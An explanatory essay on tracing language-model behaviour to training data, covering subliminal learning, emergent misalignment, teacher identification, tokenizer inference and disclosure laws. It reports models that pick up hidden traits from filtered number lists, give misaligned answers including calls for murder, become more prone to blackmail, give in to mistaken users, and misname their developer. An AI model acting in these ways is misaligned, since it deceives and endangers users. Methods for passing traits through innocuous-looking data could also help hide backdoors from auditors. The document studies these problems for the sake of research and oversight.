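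The other reading is that the format or the model's phrasing mattered, since human text on the same topics produced so much less misalignment. The table somewhat exaggerates this difference, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share was about 6.7% with human text and 11.5% with model-written pairs. Part of the trouble is that a web page is a strange reply to a user, and training on a thousand of them damages a chatbot.

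The study can't separate the effect of format from that of phrasing, because the model-written pairs had both a proper question-and-answer format and a model's phrasing. Separating the two would require answers written by people on the same topics in the same format. The samples are also small. A typical result is based on 240 answers, so 10.42% is 25 answers.

The villain pages in the pretraining data may still have played a role. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the model's role as an assistant. To test this, they would have had to add or remove such pages before or during pretraining, which they could not afford. Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI makes the idea plausible. But a researcher with only the web corpus would find the villain pages and miss the thousand short pairs that changed the model's behavior.

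### Preferences hidden in numbers

The villain pages share a subject with the behavior, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a teacher model can also pass on a trait through data on a subject completely unrelated to it. They call this subliminal learning.

The main experiment in "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a teacher and a student. The researchers told the teacher that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about animals had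 no comparable effect.

More worrying traits spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it write number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of aligned teachers.

They also tried written solutions to grade-school math problems, which are closer to the data developers use. They discarded the 56% of the teacher's solutions that were incorrect or that GPT-4.1 judged misaligned. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

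Hidden references to the trait are an unlikely explanation. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most frequent outputs by hand. They also asked a model to identify the trait from the data, and it did no better than chance. Putting all the number lists in the student's prompt, instead of training it on them, did not make it favor owls either.

A resemblance search can't find the cause here. If the query is an answer praising owls, a search of a web corpus will return birdwatching blogs. Searching the student's fine-tuning data won't help either, because that data is lists of numbers, with only digits and punctuation. Yet those lists account for the whole rise from 12% to over 60%, since the student had no other fine-tuning data.

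### Why matching numbers can teach a love of owls

Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this must happen in a simplified case where the teacher and student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small training step toward a trait, and the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student then also moves toward the trait, unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular.

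A toy model with two outputs, a number and a liking for owls, shows why. The gradients of these outputs are g_n and g_o.

1. The teacher trains to like owls, which moves its parameters by ε·g_o, where ε is a small step size.
2. Its number changes too, by ε(g_n · g_o), because both outputs depend on the same parameters.
3. The student trains to match the new number, which moves its parameters by αε(g_n · g_o)·g_n, where α is its own step size.
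4. The student's liking for owls therefore changes by αε(g_n · g_o)².

A square can't be negative, so the student's preference for owls never falls. For example, if g_n = (2, 1), g_o = (1, 1) and both step sizes are 0.1, the preference rises by 0.01 × 3² = 0.09.

If the student is a different model, its own gradients replace one of the two factors in the square, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the student's number has the same gradient as the teacher's, but its liking for owls has the gradient (1, −3). Even if the student starts with the same number as the teacher, matching the teacher's new number changes its liking for owls by 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03.

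The experiments break several of the theorem's assumptions. The students took many training steps, learned from sampled text instead of the teacher's full probabilities, and were trained only on filtered data. The effect still occurred, so the theorem helps explain it but doesn't predict when it will occur or how strong it will be.

### Whether the teacher and student must be related

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's number lists reliably passed its preference to a student model only when the two shared a base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, but they reportedly started from the same parameters. If this limit is strict, hidden traits could spread when a company distills its own models but not when it distills a competitor's.

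Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for three animals. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats went from never naming cats to naming them in a few percent of its answers. A Qwen model trained on the same lists named cats 57% to 80% of the time.

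Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the limit most thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mainly with very small models. When a student shared its teacher's base model, 97% of training runs gave it a stronger preference than any control student had, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the base models differed in both starting parameters and the order of training data, 19% of runs met that standard, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but without one, number lists usually have a tiny effect.

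Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student continues passages of public text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different base models in 26 of 30 pairings. The training text was all either public or the student's own, and the researchers screened it for references to the animal. The preference passes through the teacher's probabilities, which no text search covers. Part of the mechanism is fairly ordinary, though, since words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten likeliest tokens over a hundred times as often as in the untrained model. Excluding animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

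How much this matters for commercial models is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on context. One Qwen student named the wolf 50% of the time when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but 13% of the time without it, close to its original 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters of a small model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it is clearly fragile.

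Ordinary language can carry hidden effects between unrelated models more easily than numbers can. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, began with an existing preference dataset that contained no Spanish. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to answer in Spanish would favor the preferred answer over the rejected one:

score = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁺ | p)] − [log P(r⁻ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

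Here p is the prompt, s is the instruction, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs began to answer in Spanish, and such effects transferred across model families. Each pair is slightly correlated with the behavior, but the correlations add up, much as they did in the neutral pairs that made Olmo 3 give in to users.

### Influence scores on data that resembles nothing

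Influence scores don't depend on a shared subject, so they could in principle succeed where resemblance fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three gradient methods on number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal, using three models and three animals per model.

The best method, EK-FAC, sometimes worked very well. For a Qwen student whose teacher preferred dogs, training on only the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all the data. It was much less successful for elephants on the same model. Scoring whole lists instead of tokens was less reliable still, and for Olmo 3 no method clearly worked except on dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

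A simpler signal usually worked better: the few tokens where teachers with different favorite animals would choose differently. The teachers' lists would otherwise be almost the same, and these tokens carry much of the preference. Finding them requires access to several alternative teachers, which an outsider is unlikely to have. EK-FAC doesn't need the other teachers, but it does need the student's parameters and the actual number lists, so someone with only a proxy corpus can't use it.

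Even correctly tracing a behavior to its training data may not explain much. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that someone who traced a behavior to the right number lists still wouldn't know how the lists were related to the behavior.

### Gemini's doubts about the date

Google DeepMind studied habits that a real model had picked up, rather than artificial cases such as number lists and planted preferences. Its comparison of Gemini and Olmo post-training found that replacing a few hundred answers removed a trait but deleting them did not. The study also tested whether a trait depends on which model wrote the answers.

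The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to Ai2's prompts, starting from the same pretrained model each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set, and the fourth was Ai2's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. No set contained human-written answers, so the experiment compares only model teachers.

The students' doubts about the date and tendency to blackmail largely depended on the teacher. Their scores moved toward their teachers' scores with Kimi and GLM as well as with Gemini. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying the answer is wrong, barely depended on the teacher. It fell when the team switched from Google's own prompts to Ai2's, so it may come from the prompts or from answers specific to them.

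The pretrained model was the same in all four runs, so it can't account for the differences in date confusion between them. Pretraining may well contribute to the confusion, though, and someone with only public text could reasonably explain it that way. Pretraining data that ends before 2026 could lead a model to give an earlier date, and many web pages discuss chatbots that get the date wrong.

Google DeepMind doubts that this is subliminal learning, partly because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument. A more persuasive observation is that the students doubted the date less than their teachers did but committed blackmail more, which doesn't look like simple copying. Much of the transfer also came from recognizable material, namely the answers with dates or role-play.

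Even so, resemblance would have been an unreliable guide. Blackmail increased in a run where the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset and kept Ai2's answers for everything else. Gemini or the original teacher had refused to answer each of the 89 prompts. They made up under 1% of the data, and few people looking for the source of blackmail would think to examine refusals.

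The team calls this work informal and preliminary, but for these two traits, an outsider would learn more from knowing which model wrote the fine-tuning answers than from any number of similar web pages.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Occasionally a model's output seems to identify the model that wrote its training data. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it, and gave a link to OpenAI's site when asked for technical details. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that iFlytek denied Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used datasets that contain OpenAI links.

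A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to say that it is ChatGPT because some of those answers say so. A model trained on recent web pages may learn to say the same from the thousands of published conversations there in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. A search of public text will find matches in both cases, so finding them doesn't show which kind of training produced the claim.

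Such mistakes are common. Li and colleagues found them in 7 of 27 models, and *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. In *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain questioned 16 models indirectly, through puzzles, stories and pictures. The models directly claimed a false identity in anywhere from almost none of their conversations (GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast) to 82% of them (MiniMax M2.5).

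The five models that Krishna and Jain single out as most prone to claiming a false identity all come from companies that US agencies have accused of distillation. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because those companies made 9 of the 16 models and the count includes false identities that don't belong to an alleged teacher.

Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves with those of the models they claimed to be. The outputs differed, and the team concluded that the confused models were hallucinating. This difference is good evidence against a rebranded copy but weak evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn from a modest number of ChatGPT's answers and still write differently overall.

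A model can also learn from a teacher without adopting its name. Microsoft's Phi-4 relied heavily on outputs from GPT models, yet it didn't have the highest score for identity confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). It mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. When asked in the same study who had developed "PersonGPT", Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer, so some false claims about developers may have no specific source.

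A model giving its correct name is also weak evidence that it didn't learn from another model. Krishna and Jain found that false identity claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, though they haven't confirmed this. A few training examples with the right name could suppress the false claims and leave everything else the model learned from a teacher in place.

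Better evidence would come from observations that the two explanations predict differently:

| What to examine | Result that favors distillation | Result that favors web text |
|---|---|---|
| Names the model gives | Mostly one teacher, even one that the web rarely mentions | Names roughly in proportion to their frequency on the web |
| Versions it names | A version released after its web data ends | Only versions that its web data covers |
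| Stages of training | The habit first appears after training on another model's answers | The pretrained version already does it when it plays an assistant |
| Retraining | The name changes when a different model writes the answers | The habit fades after the removal of web pages about chatbots |

The developers that models name are a small hint about where their training data came from. In *Just Ask*, five models claimed OpenAI as their developer, four claimed DeepSeek and four claimed Anthropic. The web surely contains far more about ChatGPT than about Claude, so web frequency alone doesn't explain these figures well. *Just Ask* suggests that data from these companies dominates fine-tuning datasets. But some models gave more than one name, and the sample is small.

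Developers can also distill a model without any contact with the teacher's developer, by training on the large collections of chatbot answers that people publish. The resulting model would test positive on every test for distillation in the table, so none of these tests could show that its developer broke another company's rules.

Retraining is the strongest test, and it is feasible for at least one developer, Ai2, which *Just Ask* lists among the developers of models that claimed to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers could find the examples in Ai2's data that name another developer, rewrite them, retrain the model, and see whether it still misidentifies itself.

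## How an outsider can check a credit given to public text

An outsider can test an explanation of an Olmo model's behavior by retraining the model, but can check only indirectly whether public text caused a closed model's behavior. Most of these indirect checks can provide evidence against crediting public text, but none can prove that the credit is correct.

### Six checks on the credited text

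The table lists the checks in rough order of cost.

| Check | What it needs | Result that counts against the credited text |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Dated examples of the behavior, and the text's publication date | The behavior is older than the text |
| Spread | Outputs from several product settings | Most cases come from one setting |
| Stage of training | The model before and after post-training | Only the finished model shows the behavior |
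| Traces of another source | The model's tokenizer, or its probabilities for given texts | The traces fit a particular teacher or dataset |
| Surrogate | A model trained only on the proxy corpus | The surrogate doesn't show the behavior |
| Training on the credited text | A model to fine-tune, the credited text, and comparison text | The credited text has no more effect than the comparison text |

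The date check would have ruled out the blog post that some readers credited with ChatGPT's goblins. The check can mislead when a page repeats older material, so a researcher should look for earlier copies before rejecting the explanation. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a page influenced the model, because millions of other pages pass it too.

If one setting produces far more than its share of the cases, something specific to that setting is probably involved. It may be a training reward or a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Testing the model through the developer's programming interface, without the product's system prompt, helps to tell these apart. Public text may still have contributed even when the cases are concentrated in one setting, as they were with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

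Outsiders can compare versions from before and after post-training for Llama and Olmo, but not for most closed models. A pretrained model doesn't naturally answer as an assistant, so a habit may be missing only because the model isn't holding a conversation. Starting it off with a few lines of dialogue reduces this problem. A habit that does appear in the pretrained version didn't necessarily come from the web, because developers often release that version after mid-training, which can include a lot of synthetic text.

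If a surrogate trained on public text shows the behavior, public text can be enough to produce it, though the closed model may still have learned it from other data. If the surrogate doesn't show the behavior, as in the flattery example, the missing data becomes a more likely source, but the surrogate may also be too small. Researchers can check this by adding a few examples of the behavior to its training data. If it still doesn't learn the behavior, they can't conclude anything from its failure to learn it from public text.

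A surrogate trained on web text from after 2022 could pick up a chatbot's habit from the ChatGPT answers in that text. Training the surrogate to imitate the closed model would invalidate the check for the same reason. Even a good surrogate represents a training recipe better than one finished model, so a quirk that arose by chance in one release could be missing from a surrogate with perfect data. Zhang and colleagues note this limitation in their rank correlations, which depend on many retrained copies of the target.

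Fine-tuning a model on the credited text is the most direct of these tests, and Vetter and colleagues' work on villain pages shows why it needs a comparison with random text. Random text is a weak comparison, though, so to credit a particular page, a researcher should also show that it has more effect than other pages on the same subject and in the same format. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate of some behavior and a 4% rate at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 280 answers from each model. The test also needs more than one training run. A positive result still overstates the text's importance, because a thousand pages make up all of the fine-tuning data but a negligible part of the pretraining data.

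### Identifying a teacher

When the suspected missing data is another model's output, it is worth checking the student model's text for traces of its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on answers from five possible teachers. A classifier that looked at common sequences of four parts of speech identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 20%. Picking the teacher whose answers most resembled the student's did barely better than chance, and picking the teacher that assigned the student's text the highest probability also failed.

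Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher T, they collected answers to a set of prompts and computed

score(T) = average over T's answers of (error of the earlier version − error of the student).

The error is the average negative log probability per token, so a high score means that the student predicts T's answers better than its earlier version did. Subtracting one error from the other removes much of the effect of some text being easy for any model to predict. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the team had trained. Without the subtraction, it never picked the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. In the cases the team tested, 32 training examples were enough to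 identify the teacher.

The method also worked on seven publicly released models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, with ten candidates to choose from. But when the team used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Most closed models don't show their full reasoning, so they will tend to score too low when someone tries to trace distillation from them, and an open model with visible reasoning could get the credit instead.

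The method pointed to DeepSeek R1 when applied to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The release dates fit, since the preview version used as the reference came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS are much harder to interpret. R1 and a QwQ preview ranked highest, but the team used the far older GPT-2 XL as the reference because no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS exists. They suggest that all three models may have a connection to OpenAI's o1, since a match between two models can mean that both learned from a third.

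Rawat and colleagues also looked for a more specific trace, the unusual characters that o1 and o3 often use. Four student models trained on o1's answers favored these characters over plain substitutes by 0.057 to 0.073 on the team's measure. A Gemma model that the team did not expect to have learned from o1 scored 0.037. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.937, over ten times as high as any of the four students. A gap that large probably comes partly from the old DeepSeek model used as the reference, so I would treat it as a reason to investigate further.

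This kind of test needs the student's probabilities for text that someone else wrote, which mostly limits it to models with downloadable weights. The experiments also assume a single teacher and ordinary fine-tuning. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would pick if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the training data secret. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a training text. The order of the merges therefore contains information about that text.

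Suppose that pair A occurs 10 times per thousand characters in English and twice in code, while pair B occurs 4 times in English and 8 times in code. If the tokenizer merged B first, B was more common in the mix. With e and c as the shares of English and code,

4e + 8c > 10e + 2c, so c > e.

Code must therefore make up more than half of the mix. Thousands of merges can narrow the shares much further. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this idea to released tokenizers and estimated that the GPT-4o tokenizer was trained on 39% non-English text, and the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers on about 60% code.

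These are shares of the tokenizer's training text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several commercial tokenizers, including those of Gemini and DeepSeek, as trained on the model's pretraining data. Other developers may train the tokenizer on a different mix or reuse an existing one. Llama 3's tokenizer extends the one OpenAI made for GPT-3.5, so part of its vocabulary reflects OpenAI's choices. An outsider can also learn almost nothing about post-training from a tokenizer, because the developer normally fixes the tokenizer before pretraining begins.

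Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, found that a token's position in the merge order relates to its frequency in a similar way across very different corpora. They used this relation to estimate the frequency of individual tokens in hidden data, then added up the estimates by category. On SmolLM, an open model whose data is known, the estimated category shares had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the 2024 method.

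That test also contains an example of misplaced credit. About 11% of SmolLM's data is Cosmopedia-v2, a set of textbooks and other texts written by a model. The team deliberately fitted their estimator without the real components, and used a mixture of Wikipedia and arXiv text to represent Cosmopedia-v2. Their estimate of its share could be accurate, but a researcher who didn't know the real components would report that 11% of the data was encyclopedia and scientific writing. The method divides every token among the categories on its list, so the shares always add up to 100% and a category that isn't on the list gets nothing.

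In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a particular dataset was in a tokenizer's training text. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token. If it occurs 950 times in the rest of the text and 200 times in the dataset, it becomes a token only if the developer included the dataset. A string with a million other occurrences would become a token anyway, so the useful evidence comes from tokens that are rare elsewhere but common in the dataset.

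To find out how many rare tokens to expect by chance, Jain and colleagues train 8 to 20 tokenizers of their own, each on a known selection of datasets. They then compute

z = (rare-token score with the real tokenizer − average score with tokenizers trained without the dataset) / standard deviation of those scores.

A high z suggests that the developer used the dataset. This approach could help test whether the developer used a licensed archive, if the publisher lent the archive to the researcher. It works on whole datasets, however, and its results are less consistent when false accusations have to be very rare. The researcher also has to train the comparison tokenizers on text similar to the developer's, which is difficult when that text is secret.

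### How a method could answer "not in this corpus"

Jain and colleagues' comparison with tokenizers that lacked the dataset is what most attribution tools are missing. Pang and colleagues define tracing after the fact as choosing the candidate with the greatest influence on the output. By that definition there is always an answer. A tool can avoid this by setting a threshold τ:

answer = the top document if its score is above τ, otherwise "not in this corpus".

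The difficulty is choosing the threshold τ. A researcher needs outputs whose real source is definitely absent from the corpus, and sets τ so that few of them are credited to a document. Nasr and colleagues did this for exact matches, using recent news articles to set a minimum length of 50 tokens.

A threshold also has to suit the size of the corpus. If each irrelevant document has a probability p of scoring above τ, and the documents are independent, the probability of at least one false match among N documents is

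1 − (1 − p)^N.

With three billion documents, keeping this below 5% requires a p of about 1 in 60 billion. Real documents aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a threshold that works on a small test collection can fail on a web crawl.

A document that clears the threshold is less likely to be the true source when more of the training data is missing from the corpus. Suppose a tool names the right document for 60% of outputs whose source is in the corpus and names none for the other 40%. Suppose it also wrongly names a document for 5% of outputs whose source is missing.

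| Outputs whose source is missing | Share of named documents that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 43% |

The same tool is excellent in the first case and almost useless in the last, and an outsider doesn't know which case applies.

Rawat and colleagues tested this kind of threshold for teachers. They named a teacher only if its score beat the runner-up's by more than τ, with statistical significance, on two separate sets of prompts. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates, so the right answer was "none of these".

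| Examples used to set the threshold | Correct decisions from the margin alone | Students given a false teacher when the true one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Included other students of the same teacher | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| Included only students of other teachers | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |

In avoiding false answers, the full test also missed correct ones. When the true teacher was on the list, the test identified it for only 13 of the 19 students, and for only one of the seven whose teacher was a Llama model that doesn't produce long reasoning.

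The threshold was reliable when the team could set it using examples from the missing teacher. An outsider studying licensed archives or private preference data usually has no examples of the missing data. The best available substitute is to build a difficult test from public data by hiding documents whose role is known and leaving in others on the same subject. Li and colleagues' anti-documents, which keep an article's subject but drop its facts, would be useful for this.

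### What disclosure laws require

Developers could make these guesses unnecessary by saying what they used. The summaries that the EU's AI Act requires have to cover all stages from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form:

| Kind of data | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
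| Licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Their names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether it used any, from which products, and of what type |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, the names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about other models used |
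| Human labels and preferences | A description under "other sources" |
| Pages it scraped from the web | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |

OpenAI would therefore only have to tick "yes" and "text" on the form to report its contract with News Corp. The Commission explains that rightsholders already know about their own licences, and that it wanted to protect trade secrets. The form doesn't require the proportions of different sources. It offers three ranges for the total amount of text, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

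Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. For a developer with 6 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff is 180 billion tokens, over a hundred times the size of OLMo 2's whole post-training set. A small fine-tuning set that shapes much of an assistant's behavior could therefore be mentioned only in a general description.

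The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports five published summaries found by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission scheduled enforcement to start on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

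California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires a high-level summary that covers the sources of the training data, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The disclosure about personal information may reveal something about user data. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

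xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. A federal judge refused on March 5 to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, so the law remained in force.

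Even an honest and complete summary under either law would not let an outsider attribute a model's behavior to particular documents. Two developers could submit identical forms even if only one had trained on a particular article. If 20% of a model's data was licensed news, it would not follow that news caused 20% of some behavior, since even a tiny set of preference data can determine a habit.

The summaries are more useful for deciding how much to trust a credit given to public text. A "yes" for licensed text or user data means that relevant documents may be missing from the proxy corpus. The names of models that generated synthetic data are even more useful, because researchers can use them as candidates for teacher identification.

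### Access for auditors

An auditor who promised confidentiality could search the complete training data for a given document, look at the reward signals, and report the result without publishing the data. EU law doesn't provide for this kind of check. The Commission's notice says that the AI Office may verify whether a developer completed the form correctly, but will not examine whether particular works were in the training data. The notice also encourages developers to tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given website, but this is voluntary.

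An auditor would need to delete or relabel examples and retrain the model, not just read the data, because attribution often fails even when the full data is available. Repeating pretraining for each question would take far too much compute, but repeating part of post-training could be practical, and much of a model's distinctive behavior seems to arise there.

The public would have to trust an auditor's result without being able to reproduce it. The auditor could also examine only the data that the developer still has and chooses to hand over. OpenAI, for example, has already destroyed two of its book datasets. A developer could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its data when it trains the model. The auditor could then confirm that the files had not changed since, but not that the fingerprint covered all the training data.

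### Hiding one kind of data

An outsider can measure the size of the error from missing data without any closed developer's cooperation. They can take a fully open model and hide one kind of its training data from the attribution method, without changing the model itself.

1. Choose behaviors whose causes retraining has already established, such as Olmo 3's habit of giving in to mistaken users, which depends on the labels in its preference data. Include some simple ones, such as planted facts.
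2. Run the attribution with all the data visible, and record how often it finds the known cause.
3. Hide one kind of data, such as preference pairs, synthetic math or academic papers, and run the attribution again.
4. Record what now ranks first, how often the method answers "not in this corpus", and whether readers who don't know about the hidden data find the new explanation convincing.
5. Retrain without the newly credited documents, and separately without the same number of random ones, to see whether the credited documents had any effect.
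6. Repeat the attribution with a surrogate trained only on the visible data, since an outsider would have to use one.

Without the second step, a researcher could blame the missing data for a failure that would have occurred anyway. Copies of the hidden text that remain in the visible data can also change the result, so the researcher should run the experiment both with and without them.

Most of this takes little compute. Hiding data from a resemblance search only requires leaving it out of the index, which changes the remaining documents' ranks but not their scores. Influence scores for visible documents also stay the same if they are computed from the original model. The last two steps take the most compute, but using small models or changing only post-training would reduce it.

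The three views predict different results. If defenders of proxy corpora are right, the credit will usually move to text of the same kind, and removing enough of that text will weaken the behavior. If the critics are right, the credit will move to pages on the same subject that readers find convincing, but removing those pages won't change the behavior. If attribution fails mainly for other reasons, the results will be poor even when no data is hidden, and hiding data will make them only slightly worse.

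Rawat and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they removed the true teacher. Their candidates were models instead of documents, and each student had only three wrong candidates left. A search of a proxy corpus has billions of wrong candidates and usually no threshold.
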